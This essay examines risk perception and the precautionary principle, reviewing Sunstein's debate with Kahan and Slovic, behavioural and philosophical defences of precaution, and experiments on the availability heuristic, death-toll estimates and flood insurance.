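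According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), one well-known experiment grew out of this debate. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Slovic gave 1,111 American adults a small table of invented results. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. Only 75 per cent of the users improved, compared with 84 per cent of the others, but many people decide that the cream works because 223 is the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns in public. The researchers also varied the column headings, so that the correct answer sometimes favoured the cream or the ban and sometimes counted against it.

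Political outlook made little difference to how people read the skin-cream table. With the gun table, participants did much better when the correct answer suited their politics. The gap was 25 percentage points among people who were poor with numbers and 45 points among people who were good with them. The contrast between those two groups is doubtful, since Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand reported in 2023 no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. But their result is also no evidence that skill with numbers protects people from the bias.

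The main finding is awkward for Sunstein, who tends to blame quick, intuitive thinking and hopes that slower and more careful thinking will correct it. It is also awkward for anyone who wants to treat culturally shaped beliefs as values. The participants who misread the gun table made a mistake in arithmetic, and their values helped cause it. (The experiment tested how people interpret evidence in front of them, so it gives only indirect support to the idea that values decide what people remember.)

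### The exchange in the *Harvard Law Review*

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein proposed giving more power over risk to expert agencies that use cost-benefit analysis and are insulated from politics. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), a review of the book, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argued that he had left out cultural cognition. They claimed that cultural cognition better explains why individuals differ over risk, why experts disagree with one another and why political conflict over risk is so intense. A bias that everyone shares can't easily explain any of these.

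Kahan and colleagues objected to Sunstein's proposal because, if public fears express cultural values, agencies that disregard those fears also disregard what people want their society to be like. They conceded that doing so may be defensible. When a government regulates guns or nuclear power, it seems to endorse one group's way of life over another's, and a dry calculation of costs and benefits may avoid that conflict. They still preferred to look for procedures that would make regulation both rational and respectful of different worldviews, though they admitted this was difficult.

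In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that cultural cognition is a product of *bounded rationality*, meaning the limits on people's time, knowledge and reasoning, and so can't be an alternative to it. He traced cultural differences largely to people taking their beliefs from those around them and letting their moral commitments affect what they accept as fact. On this account, the two neighbours could differ because each hears mostly from like-minded friends and so has a different stock of examples. Small availability cascades within each group would then add to the difference. Sunstein accepted that a democratic government should respond to citizens' values, but held that officials may disregard citizens' factual errors.

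Kahan and Slovic (2006) replied in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that cultural worldviews pervade the risk assessments of both ordinary people and experts. They thought a real commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing public perceptions as products of bounded rationality. They were most concerned that officials who treat a belief as a mere mistake will give it no weight, even though it expresses how people value the activity.

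The two sides agree, more than their tone suggests, that values influence factual beliefs. In his reply, Sunstein largely accepts the mechanism but considers the result an error. Kahan's side seems to explain the causes of fear better, because Sunstein's earlier account did little to explain why one group fears guns and another fears gun control. In his reply, Sunstein attributes this difference to social influence and moral commitment, which are close to what his critics had proposed.

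Sunstein's position on policy is stronger. Suppose most voters believe that a pesticide will give cancer to one child in 4,000 because they distrust large farming companies, but the true figure is one in 250,000. Their distrust may deserve consideration. But if the government acts on the false number, it may ban the pesticide and leave a more dangerous substitute on the market, which the voters wouldn't want either. They can also express their distrust directly, for example by supporting stricter rules on large farms. And since cultural groups fear different things, deferring to "public" fears would often mean choosing one group's beliefs over another's. Kahan and Slovic are right, though, that experts make value judgments too. Experts who measure risk by annual deaths have decided that consent and fairness don't count towards it, and no study of mortality can justify that decision.

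### Separating a value from a mistake

The dispute would be easier to settle if researchers could tell which fears rest on values. One way to find out is to correct people's factual beliefs. If a man opposes nuclear power because he expects 100,000 deaths from an accident, convincing him that the figure is nearer 3,300 should reduce his opposition. If it doesn't, he probably objects for another reason. The researcher has to check that he believes the new figure, because someone who distrusts the source will also stay opposed.

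Researchers can avoid the problem of trust by asking a hypothetical question: "Suppose the handgun ban did reduce crime. Would you support it?" People who still say no are defending a right or a way of life, and their opposition depended little on their earlier claim that bans increase crime. People who change their minds were relying on that claim, so it matters whether it was true.

Researchers can also hold the facts constant by describing two programmes that save the same number of lives at the same cost, one protecting people from a risk they chose and the other from a risk someone imposed on them. A steady preference for the second programme suggests a value, since there is no difference in deaths for participants to misjudge. A preference that depends on a vivid description looks more like a mistake, especially if participants reject it after seeing the vivid and plain versions side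 by side. Experiments on emotion and choice use roughly this design to test whether strong feelings make people ignore probability.

Another way to check whether a fear expresses a value is to see whether the person applies that value consistently. Someone may object to new medicines because patients never agreed to unknown side effects, but the patients who wait during strict testing didn't agree to the delay either. If lack of consent is really her reason, she should count it against the delay too, unless she also believes that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.

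## Two defences of precaution: it corrects neglect, and it can select risks by rule

Someone could accept nearly all of Sunstein's account of how people think and still want a precautionary principle. If people notice the dangers that come easily to mind, they will miss those that have never caused a memorable disaster, and a rule that favours caution might compensate. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, describes supporters who think the principle corrects poor reasoning about probability, whereas Sunstein thinks it results from such reasoning.

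Other defenders, mostly philosophers, answer the paralysis argument without addressing the psychology. They hold that a precautionary principle with stated conditions can apply to some risks and not others without relying on people to overlook risks.

### Certain costs and uncertain harms

The legal scholar David Dana set out the psychological defence in *A Behavioral Economic Defense of the Precautionary Principle* (2003). His argument applies, for example, to a factory whose solvent may cause cancer in twenty years. A filter would cost the owner $2 million this year. If the solvent is harmful, an unknown fraction of the people downstream will fall ill, long after today's officials have retired. Dana argued that people will risk a later, uncertain loss to avoid a certain, immediate one. Officials and voters will therefore tend to do without the filter even when it is worth the money, and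 the precautionary principle counteracts this tendency.

Dana also said that the principle may lead to "the generation of more information" (quoted in Farber). A company that may sell a solvent until someone proves harm has a reason not to test it, and requiring the company to show that the solvent is safe gives it a reason to do so.

Dana and Sunstein both rely on people's dislike of losses, Dana to defend the precautionary principle and Sunstein to criticise it, but they count different things as the loss. Going without a new crop feels like a missed gain, as Sunstein argued, but an order to fit a filter takes money the owner already has. Both could be right about different hazards, in which case people would be too cautious about new activities and not cautious enough about established ones they earn their living from.

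However, Dana's argument has trouble with small probabilities. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble had the larger expected loss (3,200), yet 92 per cent preferred it, as Dana would predict. But when people chose between losing 5 pounds for certain and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000, 83 per cent took the certain loss. People who read that a disaster is very unlikely will often pay to avoid it, as with Sunstein's sure loss of $20. Many of the dangers that campaigners cite are very unlikely, so Dana's defence seems to fail for those dangers, unless people treat small probabilities differently when nobody has stated the odds.

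### Learning the odds from experience

Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev found such a difference in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Half of their 100 students read descriptions of two gambles, including the probabilities, and chose one. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, one for each gamble. Each press showed an outcome drawn from that button's gamble, and the students could press as often as they liked before making one choice that counted.

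One of the six problems offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The certain loss was the choice of 64 per cent of the students who read the odds, but only 28 per cent of those who sampled. The first group behaved as if the rare loss were more likely than 10 per cent, and the second as if it were less likely.

The samplers typically drew only about 15 times in total across the two buttons, and small samples often contain no rare events. Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of striking in any year, independently of other years, and a person judges the risk by the last 20 years.

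1. The chance of a quiet year is 0.99, so the chance of 20 quiet years in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.82.
2. Among 1,000 people living in separate places, about 818 have therefore never seen the disaster. About 165 have seen it once, and about 17 more than once.
3. The average frequency across all their records is the true one, 1 per cent. But hardly anyone has a record that looks like the average. Most people have seen a rate of zero, and those who saw one disaster have seen a rate of 5 per cent.
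4. Suppose the disaster costs $1,000 and a precaution that prevents it costs $5 a year. The expected loss is $10 a year, so the precaution is worth buying.
5. If everyone goes by experience alone, 818 people refuse it. The 165 would pay up to $50 a year, five times what it is worth.

A person would need 299 years of records to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the disaster at least once. If it strikes a whole country at once, everyone has the same record, so the public will be complacent in most periods and alarmed in a few. This may be why people buy insurance after a flood.

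Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined later experiments of this kind in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), which covered more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap between people who read the odds and people who learned them by sampling was robust, though its size depended on the kind of problem. Small samples were its largest cause, because people stopped before they had seen every possible outcome. Some gap remained even when the samples closely matched the true odds, so people may also weigh probabilities differently when they learn them by sampling.

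Small samples help explain the neglect, which makes it look less like a failure of reasoning. Someone who feels fairly safe after 20 quiet years is drawing a sensible conclusion from too little evidence. Telling her the true odds should help, but people who read the odds of rare events, rather than learning them from experience, tend to give those events too much weight.

For some hazards, these findings support Dana's argument. People will probably take too little precaution against a danger they judge by their own uneventful experience, but the same research suggests that they may take too much against one they know from reports, as most people know nuclear accidents. Experience and reports mix more in real life than in a laboratory, since a person who has never seen a flood can still read about one.

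Experts have a sampling problem too. In a fat-tailed distribution, extreme outcomes are more likely than a bell curve would suggest. Farber, drawing on the economist Martin Weitzman, explains that they are still so rare that the data seldom include any, which makes it hard to estimate how likely the worst ones are. Some agencies leave out risks they can't quantify. Farber's example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused for this reason to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements.

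### Dangers that nobody remembers

Weber applied the same research to global warming in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). She argued that people take precautions when they feel worried and seldom when they merely know a statistic. Worry can come from recent personal experience, but in 2006 few people in many parts of the world had suffered noticeable harm from warming. It can also come from a description that arouses dread. Scientists described warming in terms of averages and decades, which did not arouse dread. Weber suggested showing people simulations of what warming would do to places they care about.

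This account has to explain why a described risk failed to alarm people, when the students who read about rare losses gave them extra weight. Weber's answer, that the kind of description matters, is plausible. If it is right, researchers cannot predict the public's reaction just from knowing that people learned of a danger second-hand, and have to measure how the description makes them feel.

Sunstein (2005) had already applied availability to climate change in *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change*. His theory predicts the neglect that Weber describes, so the disagreement is about whether a precautionary principle is a good remedy.

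Jonathan Wiener, whose comparison of European and American precaution Sunstein cites, extended the worry to the rarest disasters in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016). He gave three reasons why societies neglect them:

- No examples come to mind, which he calls the *unavailability heuristic*.
- People grow numb as the number of possible victims rises, so a million deaths do not feel a thousand times worse than a thousand deaths.
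- Lawsuits and penalties deter too little. A company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, and no court may be left to punish one that destroys a society.

In Wiener's account, experts worry about such disasters more than the public does, which reverses the pattern at Love Canal. He argues that the best reason for acting early is that people can't learn from a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to respond (some writers say this about advanced AI). Uncertainty alone is a weaker reason, because people can often resolve it by trying something and watching what happens. But Wiener does not endorse every precaution against catastrophe, since a precaution may carry catastrophic risks itself. For example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might prevent disastrous warming, but it might also disrupt the rains that large populations depend on.

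### Sunstein's reply

Sunstein considered this kind of defence in his 2003 article, though he did not name Dana there. He listed reasons officials might do too little, including optimism, wishful thinking and a habit of ignoring harms that appear only after some years. In his later article for The New Republic, he added that complacency can spread through a social group, much as fear does. He granted that the principle "undoubtedly leads to some good results" when people apply it with a narrow view, but he raised two objections.

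Environmental and health concerns often weigh both for and against a precaution. A regulator who learns that people neglect remote environmental harms still doesn't know whether to close a nuclear plant, because the harms from burning more coal in its place are remote too.

Even when environmental values favour only one side, the people on the other side may be easy to overlook. Sunstein mentions the potential beneficiaries of genetically modified food, but another of his examples supports the point better: the European limits on aflatoxin, a natural carcinogen found in some foods. The limits were forecast to prevent about one death a year in the European Union, where liver cancer killed 33,000 people a year. World Bank economists expected them to cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to the Union by 64 per cent. These costs were fairly certain and immediate, as in Dana's argument,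 but they fell on African farmers, who don't vote in Europe. The bias Dana describes protects people from regulation only if officials notice what those people stand to lose.

The reply shows that leaning towards precaution doesn't always correct neglect. It doesn't show that the two kinds of neglect are equally strong, so Dana could still argue that officials neglect slow pollution from established industries more than they neglect the cost of controlling it.

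Kysar (2010), in *Ecologic*, criticises both camps for selective humility. Supporters of cost-benefit analysis doubt that regulators can manage a market but expect them to predict an ecosystem, while supporters of precaution respect the complexity of ecosystems but play down the ways in which regulation goes wrong. He favours assurance bonds, which let a company go ahead with an activity if it puts up money in advance against the harm it might cause. A bond directly addresses Dana's problem, because a possible harm in twenty years costs the company something today, and it avoids forbidding an activity that may turn out to be useful. Someone still has to set the size of the bond, though, and cannot allow for dangers nobody has thought of.

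### Which way does the bias run?

If neglect is the main problem, we would expect governments to have usually acted too late. Sunstein cites a collection of case studies, *The Precautionary Principle in the 20th Century* (2002), in which governments acted too late on asbestos, sulphur dioxide, the petrol additive MTBE and other hazards. By his figures, tobacco was killing 400,000 Americans a year, and he says scientific doubt held back the campaign against it.

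Other evidence points the opposite way. According to *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, much of the pressure for risk regulation comes from public reactions to publicised future threats, many of them improbable. Sunstein cites research by James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi, who found that people seem willing to spend about $5 million to save one statistical life, while officials' clean-up decisions under the Superfund programme often implied spending hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars per cancer case prevented. The costs were certain and the cancers remote, so the bias Dana describes should have led to too little clean-up.

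Neither set of cases can show which error is more common, because each was collected by people looking for that error. But the contrast fits the research on experience fairly well. Smokers and asbestos workers lived with the hazard for decades before they fell ill, and their daily experience reassured them. Most Americans knew about toxic waste dumps from the news. There are other explanations. For example, tobacco companies had money and a reason to spread doubt, while few people defended abandoned dumps.

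Viscusi and Gayer argue that government policies are subject to behavioural biases too, so the people who apply a corrective rule may need correcting themselves. If a parliament tells its officials to be more cautious whenever a danger comes to their attention, they will be more cautious about the dangers that already frighten the public, but not about the ones that Weber and Wiener describe, which hardly anyone brings up. A general lean towards precaution could therefore make selective precaution worse. To correct neglect, a rule would have to direct attention to dangers that people are not already thinking about.

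### Gardiner's conditions

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes precautionary principles that guide action from ones that set standards of evidence and ones that prescribe a procedure. Stephen Gardiner proposed a principle that guides action in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He began with minimax (philosophers usually call it maximin), which looks only at worst cases. As a general rule it is absurd. It would forbid crossing a road to accept a good job, because a car might kill you on the way. But the political philosopher John Rawls had described circumstances in which it is reasonable, and Gardiner adapted them:

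1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities, or have good reason to distrust the ones they have.
2. They care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have possible outcomes that they could hardly accept.
4. The threats they are considering are realistic. Gardiner added this condition to keep out fantasies.

Suppose a town gets all its water from one aquifer, and a factory above it wants to switch to a new solvent that would save it a little money. Nobody can say how likely the solvent is to reach the water, but similar chemicals have leaked into aquifers before. If the solvent did reach the water, the town would become uninhabitable. All four conditions hold, so the town should refuse the switch.

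Suppose a hospital is considering a new drug for patients who will otherwise die within months. The patients have a great deal to gain, so the second condition fails and Gardiner's principle does not apply. The strong principle would forbid both using the drug and withholding it, whereas Gardiner's avoids this paralysis by leaving the case to other methods.

The principle depends heavily on the second condition, and a critic may say that this makes it nearly trivial, since a town with almost nothing to gain from the solvent hardly needs a principle to refuse it. The principle still adds that the town should not wait for a probability estimate that may never arrive. It is harder to apply when some people stand to gain a lot. Gardiner thought that climate change might meet his conditions. A rich country might lose little it cares about by cutting emissions, but a poor one that expects coal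 to provide its first reliable electricity has much more to lose.

Farber proposes a rule that does not require the gains to be unimportant. Regulators take a weighted average of the best and worst plausible cases, giving the worst case a weight α between 0 and 1. In his example, one model predicts an expected harm of $1 billion and another predicts $10 billion, and nobody knows which is right. Farber would first adjust for attitudes to risk, but if we ignore them, an α of 0.8 means regulators should act as if the harm were $8.2 billion (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1). An α of 0.3 gives $3.7 billion. A precaution that costs $5 billion and removes the whole harm is therefore worthwhile when α is 0.8 but not when it is 0.3. When α is 1, only the worst case counts, as in minimax.

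Farber concludes that this rule recommends strong precautions against climate change and weaker ones against nanotechnology. It selects between risks openly, and it makes officials consider what they might lose by restricting something. But officials still have to choose α and decide which cases are plausible enough to include.

### Steel's requirements

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, gave a more general answer to the paralysis argument in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He treats a precautionary principle as a sentence with three blanks, for how strong the evidence must be, how serious the harm must be, and what precaution to take. He says precautions must be *proportional* to how plausible and severe the threat is, and he divides this into two requirements. *Consistency* means that a version of the principle may not recommend a precaution that the same version also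 recommends against. *Efficiency* means that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

The medicines case shows how consistency works.

1. An official fills in the blanks this way: if a drug might possibly kill someone, keep it off the market until years of trials have finished.
2. She applies the same standard to the delay. A delay might possibly kill someone as well, so her version recommends against its own precaution. It fails.
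3. She asks for stronger evidence: if experiments show that a drug can cause fatal liver damage, keep it off the market until trials have finished.
4. She tries this on a hay fever drug that damages the liver in animals. No comparable evidence suggests that waiting for a hay fever drug kills people, so the precaution passes.
5. She tries it on a cancer drug with the same side effect. Early trials show that it keeps patients alive, so there is good evidence that delay kills too. The precaution fails, and she has to look for another, such as offering the drug only to patients who have no other treatment.

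On this view, Sunstein's argument shows what happens when someone fills in the blanks carelessly. Steel's test has gaps too. Several versions may pass but lead to different recommendations, so an official could still pick the one that suits her. The test also detects only the side effects someone looks for. If the official in step 2 never thinks of the waiting patients, her first version seems consistent.

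Sunstein reports that, under the European Commission's guidelines, precautionary measures should be consistent with similar measures already taken. This kind of consistency involves comparing one hazard with another, rather than comparing a precaution with its own side effects, as Steel requires. It bears more directly on selective precaution, since a government that restricts one food additive and ignores a similar one would have to explain why.

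No search will find every danger. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, interpret the principle as a rule of thumb for people who may face unfavourable surprises. Someone who has seen several chemicals turn out to have unexpected effects can reasonably infer that a new one may too, even without being able to say what they would be. This reason for caution involves no vivid image. But restrictions can also have unexpected effects, so the inference favours precaution only where experience suggests that the activity will bring worse surprises than restricting it.

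### What the conditions leave unexplained

Gardiner and Steel answer the logical claim. An official who follows Steel's steps can look at both sides and still get a definite answer. But Sunstein was attacking the strong principle. He allowed that an amended one could escape the problem, though he thought it would then look more like ordinary weighing of risks.

The psychological claim still stands, because opponents of nuclear power may not have used the rule, even if it could justify their opposition. The rule's conditions suggest a way to test whether they did. If people roughly follow Gardiner's reasoning, their support for a restriction should fall when they learn that it would make them give up something they value highly, and repeated pictures of an old accident should make no difference.

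Bias can also affect how a rule is applied, since somebody has to decide which threats are realistic and which outcomes are unacceptable. An official who has just watched a film about a meltdown may find a meltdown more realistic than she did before. She would then have a respectable argument, based on Gardiner's principle, for a fear that came from the film.

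## Does ease of recall distort judgments of risk?

An official who finds a meltdown more realistic after watching a film about one is making the mistake the availability heuristic predicts. Psychologists can test for this mistake with a simple list of names.

### The famous names

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) made audio recordings of four lists, each naming 39 well-known people. Two lists contained 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men. The other two reversed the sexes. Some participants listened to a list and wrote down the names they remembered. On average, they recalled 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 participants judged whether their list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

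Each name appeared only once, so these participants had no real evidence for their answer. But we learn little about the size of the distortion, because the true numbers were 19 and 20. Someone who chose the wrong sex may have been off by only a name or two.

Tversky and Kahneman also looked for problems in which the heuristic would fail. In another experiment, they asked whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of a word. Words that start with K come to mind more easily, and 105 of 152 participants chose the first position for most of the letters, although all five are more common in the third. But the researchers chose these five from the only eight consonants that are more common in the third position. For most other consonants, the heuristic gives the right answer.

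### Causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues applied the idea to real dangers in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978). They chose 41 causes of death, from botulism to heart disease. Some participants compared pairs of causes, judging which was more likely to kill a randomly selected American and how many times more likely it was. Others learned the annual death toll from one cause and estimated the toll from each of the rest.

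People asked which of two causes of death was more common chose correctly about 74 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. Lichtenstein and colleagues reported two biases in the errors. First, people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. Second, they overestimated some causes and underestimated others that were about equally common. Car accidents, for example, killed about 1.5 times as many Americans as diabetes, but college students estimated, on average, that they killed about 350 times as many. The researchers attributed both biases largely to availability. They described the most overestimated causes, including tornadoes, floods and homicide, as sensational, and called asthma, diabetes and stroke "quiet killers". Participants still made such errors when told to avoid them.

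Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, repeated the study in Germany. The table compares some of the median estimates from 45 students with the average annual death tolls for 1996 to 2000.

| Cause of death | Median estimate | Actual deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | 30 | 0 |
| Homicide | 1,000 | 800 |
| Motor vehicle accidents | 13,500 | 8,028 |
| Suicide | 1,603 | 11,670 |
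| Breast cancer | 4,000 | 18,249 |
| Diabetes | 400 | 21,820 |
| Stroke | 10,000 | 47,276 |
| Heart disease | 50,000 | 410,869 |

Some of these errors are very large; the students' estimate for diabetes, for example, was about 55 times too low. But people can misjudge the numbers badly and still have a fair idea of which dangers are greater. The German students picked the more common cause in 71 per cent of pairs, and most of them got a pair right once one cause was about ten times as common as the other. Hertwig and colleagues quote Sunstein's claim that people make "huge blunders" about which risks kill many people and which kill few. That is true of many of the numerical estimates, but it exaggerates how badly people rank the risks. Paying students for accuracy made no difference, so the errors probably don't come from lack of effort.

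### What noise alone can do

The first bias could appear even if nobody tended to exaggerate rare dangers. Suppose three causes of death kill 10, 100 and 1,000 people a year. Three people know these figures but aren't sure which belongs to which cause. One matches all three correctly, one swaps the two smaller figures, and one swaps the two larger.

For the rarest cause, their guesses are 10, 100 and 10. The geometric mean, an average that limits the effect of one huge guess, is about 22. For the most common cause, the guesses are 1,000, 1,000 and 100, and the geometric mean is about 464. So on average the group overestimates the rare cause and underestimates the common one. This happens because the rarest cause can only be swapped with a more common one, and the most common cause only with a rarer one.

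We can also group the causes by what people guessed. The causes that people guessed at 10 deaths really kill 10, 100 and 10, which again averages about 22. The same guesses now seem to show that people *underestimate* the dangers they consider rare.

Hertwig and colleagues found this reversal in their data. Grouping causes by the true death toll made students seem to overestimate rare causes, while grouping them by the students' estimates made students seem to underestimate them. The researchers also used the spread of the estimates to predict how often people would pick the wrong cause in a pair. The predictions correlated 0.84 with the actual error rates, and in 77 per cent of pairs people made fewer errors than noise alone would produce. Noise explains much of the first bias, though it may not explain all of it, because the two patterns were not perfect mirror images. The bias is therefore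 poor evidence that people judge by what is easy to remember.

Noise explains the second bias less well. Diabetes and breast cancer killed similar numbers of Germans, yet the students' estimate for breast cancer was ten times higher. Random mistakes should affect two equally common causes similarly, so something about the causes themselves must explain the gap. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought the main factor was how much people heard about each cause.

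### Do the errors come from the news?

Researchers counted the deaths that a local daily newspaper reported in a year. The newspaper never mentioned 19 of the 41 causes studied, including diabetes and breast cancer, but tornadoes were the eighth most frequently reported cause. Homicide was 23 per cent less common than suicide, but the newspaper reported it 9.6 times as often and gave it 15 times as much space. People also tended to give higher estimates for causes that the media covered more. Many later writers concluded that skewed news coverage distorts the public's beliefs about risk.

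Pachur (2024) points out in *The perception of dramatic risks* that Lichtenstein and colleagues never tested statistically whether people overestimate dramatic causes of death more than undramatic ones. He did so with their data and with two later replications, one German and one Swiss, that had also measured media coverage. He classified 22 causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, leaving out two he couldn't classify. He then ranked all the causes by actual deaths, media coverage and people's estimates, and looked at how far the rankings by coverage and by estimates differed from the ranking by deaths.

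The media favoured dramatic causes of death. When the results are converted into positions on a list of 41 causes, the media ranked a dramatic cause about ten places higher than an undramatic one that killed as many people. In people's own estimates, the difference was only about one place. The American data from 1978 showed a bias towards dramatic causes, but the German and Swiss data pointed to no bias. Across the three datasets, the evidence favoured no bias over a bias by about seven to one.

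The second half of Pachur's subtitle, "Biased media, but unbiased minds", overstates the evidence. When he added eight more sets of estimates from studies that had not measured media coverage, the difference grew to about two places, and the overall evidence became inconclusive. He also acknowledges that ranks can hide large errors. In the German data, suicide killed almost 15 times as many people as homicide, but the students estimated that it killed only 1.6 times as many. Because they still ranked suicide above homicide, comparing ranks makes their error look small.

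But his sorting of the causes may have made the 1978 result look stronger than it was. It relied partly on Lichtenstein and colleagues' descriptions of causes as sensational or undramatic, which they wrote *after* seeing which ones people had overestimated. To guard against this, Pachur had 250 people rate how dramatic each cause was, and the results were similar. So the original finding is probably real, but it has not replicated well.

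### Cases from one's own circle

People may instead be thinking of deaths among people they know. Tversky and Kahneman's own example of the heuristic was someone who judges the risk of heart attack by recalling cases among acquaintances. Hertwig and colleagues compared this explanation with three others:

- People recall cases among their family, friends and acquaintances and choose the cause with more cases.
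- People choose the cause whose name is more familiar. The researchers measured this by counting phrases such as "died from breast cancer" in a large archive of German newspapers and, in a second study, by timing how fast each student recognised the name of a disease.
- People keep a rough mental tally of how common each danger is, and noise pulls their estimates towards the average.
- People know only the average for a whole category, such as diseases or accidents.

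Each explanation predicts how many people will choose each cause in a pair. Suppose a separate group of participants recalls 30 deaths from heart attacks and 10 from breast cancer among people they know. Heart attacks account for 75 per cent of these deaths, so the first explanation predicts that roughly 75 per cent of people will say that heart attacks kill more.

Across 736 pairs of causes or diseases, predictions based on people's own circles were off by about 20 percentage points, and so were those based on a noisy mental tally. Familiarity was off by about 27 points and categories by about 29. (Familiarity did well for types of cancer, where it sometimes came first.)

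The two leading explanations, a noisy tally and recall of cases from people's own circles, are hard to separate because deaths among acquaintances tend to reflect deaths in the population. They are best compared on the 199 pairs in which most students chose the less common danger. A noisy tally can't predict a mistaken majority, but the recalled cases correctly predicted a mistaken majority in 162 of these pairs. They also predicted a mistaken majority in 74 pairs where most students were right. Small samples of acquaintances would produce this sort of error, much as a few years without a flood can make a rare flood seem impossible.

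Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, examined emotion as well as recall. They asked Swiss students which causes of death were more frequent, which posed a higher risk, and how much public money the government should spend to save one person from each. Recall of cases from students' own social circles predicted the answers best overall, and encounters with risks in the media hardly mattered. But dread mattered more in judgments of risk and spending than in judgments of frequency, so studies of frequency estimates alone will miss part of what drives selective precaution.

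These results support the availability heuristic but weaken Sunstein's use of it to explain availability cascades. If people judge by deaths among those they know, their errors should differ from one person to the next, whereas a cascade needs the same publicity to mislead millions of people. But in the second study, recall from a student's own circle gave a prediction in only 24 per cent of cases, because the students often knew nobody who had had either disease. They must have judged the other cases in some other way.

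### How much comes to mind, or how easily

"Ease of recall" can mean how many events you can retrieve or how easy it feels to retrieve them. If you were asked whether there are large parts of your childhood that you can't remember, you might base your answer on either one (Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli, 1998). The two usually go together. In the famous-names experiment, the famous names were easier to recall and people recalled more of them, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people relied on the number of names or the feeling of ease.

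Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated ease of recall from the number of examples recalled in *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (1991). They asked some people to describe six occasions on which they had behaved assertively, which is easy, and others to describe twelve, which is hard. The people who described twelve had more evidence of their own assertiveness but rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that such occasions were rare.

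Evan Weingarten and J. Wesley Hutchinson found a medium-sized average effect in their 2018 meta-analysis of more than 200 studies of this kind. They also found signs that journals had favoured positive results, which made the effect look larger than it was. The feeling of ease accounted for only a third to a half of the effect. The effect is therefore probably real but smaller than the early experiments suggested, and it has more than one cause.

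When people judge dangers, the number of cases they recall may matter more than how easily they recall them. In an experiment with 143 people, those who had to think of more deaths in their own social circle gave higher estimates of mortality, regardless of how long the recall took. This is the opposite of what Schwarz found for assertiveness. People can count deaths, but it is less clear which behaviour is assertive, so they may rely on ease of recall only when counting is difficult.

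How easily people can imagine a risk can also affect how likely they think it is. Sunstein describes an experiment in which students read about an invented illness supposedly spreading on their campus. Some were given symptoms that were easy to picture, such as muscle aches and severe headaches, while others were given symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. After imagining three weeks with the illness, the students given the easily pictured symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it than the other students did. This experiment is closer to Sunstein's claim about vivid dangers than the studies of death tolls are, because the students had no real cases to recall.

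### Insurance after a disaster

The clearest evidence outside the laboratory comes from insurance purchases. Sunstein reports that purchases of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake and then decline steadily as memories fade. People on flood plains are also far less likely to buy insurance when there has been no recent flood.

Justin Gallagher measured this effect for American floods in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014). The number of households with flood insurance rose by about 9 per cent in the year after a flood, then returned to its earlier level over roughly a decade. In communities that were not flooded but shared a television market with one that was, the increase was about a third as large. Carolyn Kousky found in 2017 that flood insurance purchases on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts rose by about 7 per cent in the year after a hurricane, and that the effect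 disappeared within three years. Some of these purchases were compulsory, because the government requires many households that receive disaster aid to buy flood insurance.

A rise in concern after a flood need not be a mistake, because a flood is evidence of risk. Suppose a homeowner starts with the equivalent of a 100-year record containing one flood, so she puts the annual risk at 1 per cent. If another flood comes the next year, she has two floods in 101 years and should raise her estimate to about 2 per cent. After ten more years without a flood, her estimate should still be 1.8 per cent, or two floods in 111 years. A careful learner would therefore keep most of her increased concern, whereas the households in Gallagher's data lost all of theirs. He concluded that people learn from floods but then forget them, or never learn about the earlier ones.

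The increase in communities that shared a television market is harder to interpret. Viewers may have bought insurance in response to vivid pictures of a flood on another river, even if it had little bearing on their own risk. But nearby towns often share the same weather, so the flood may have been real evidence for them as well.

Sales figures can't settle this, because residents who remember the flood may move away and newcomers may never have heard of it. Researchers would need to ask the same residents every year how likely they think a flood is. If a resident's estimate falls from 2 per cent back to 1 per cent within ten years, she has forgotten something she once knew. Researchers could also show some residents the full local flood record. Someone who learns sensibly should react less to the next flood if she has seen a long record, while someone who judges by vivid memories should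 react about as strongly as she would have without it.

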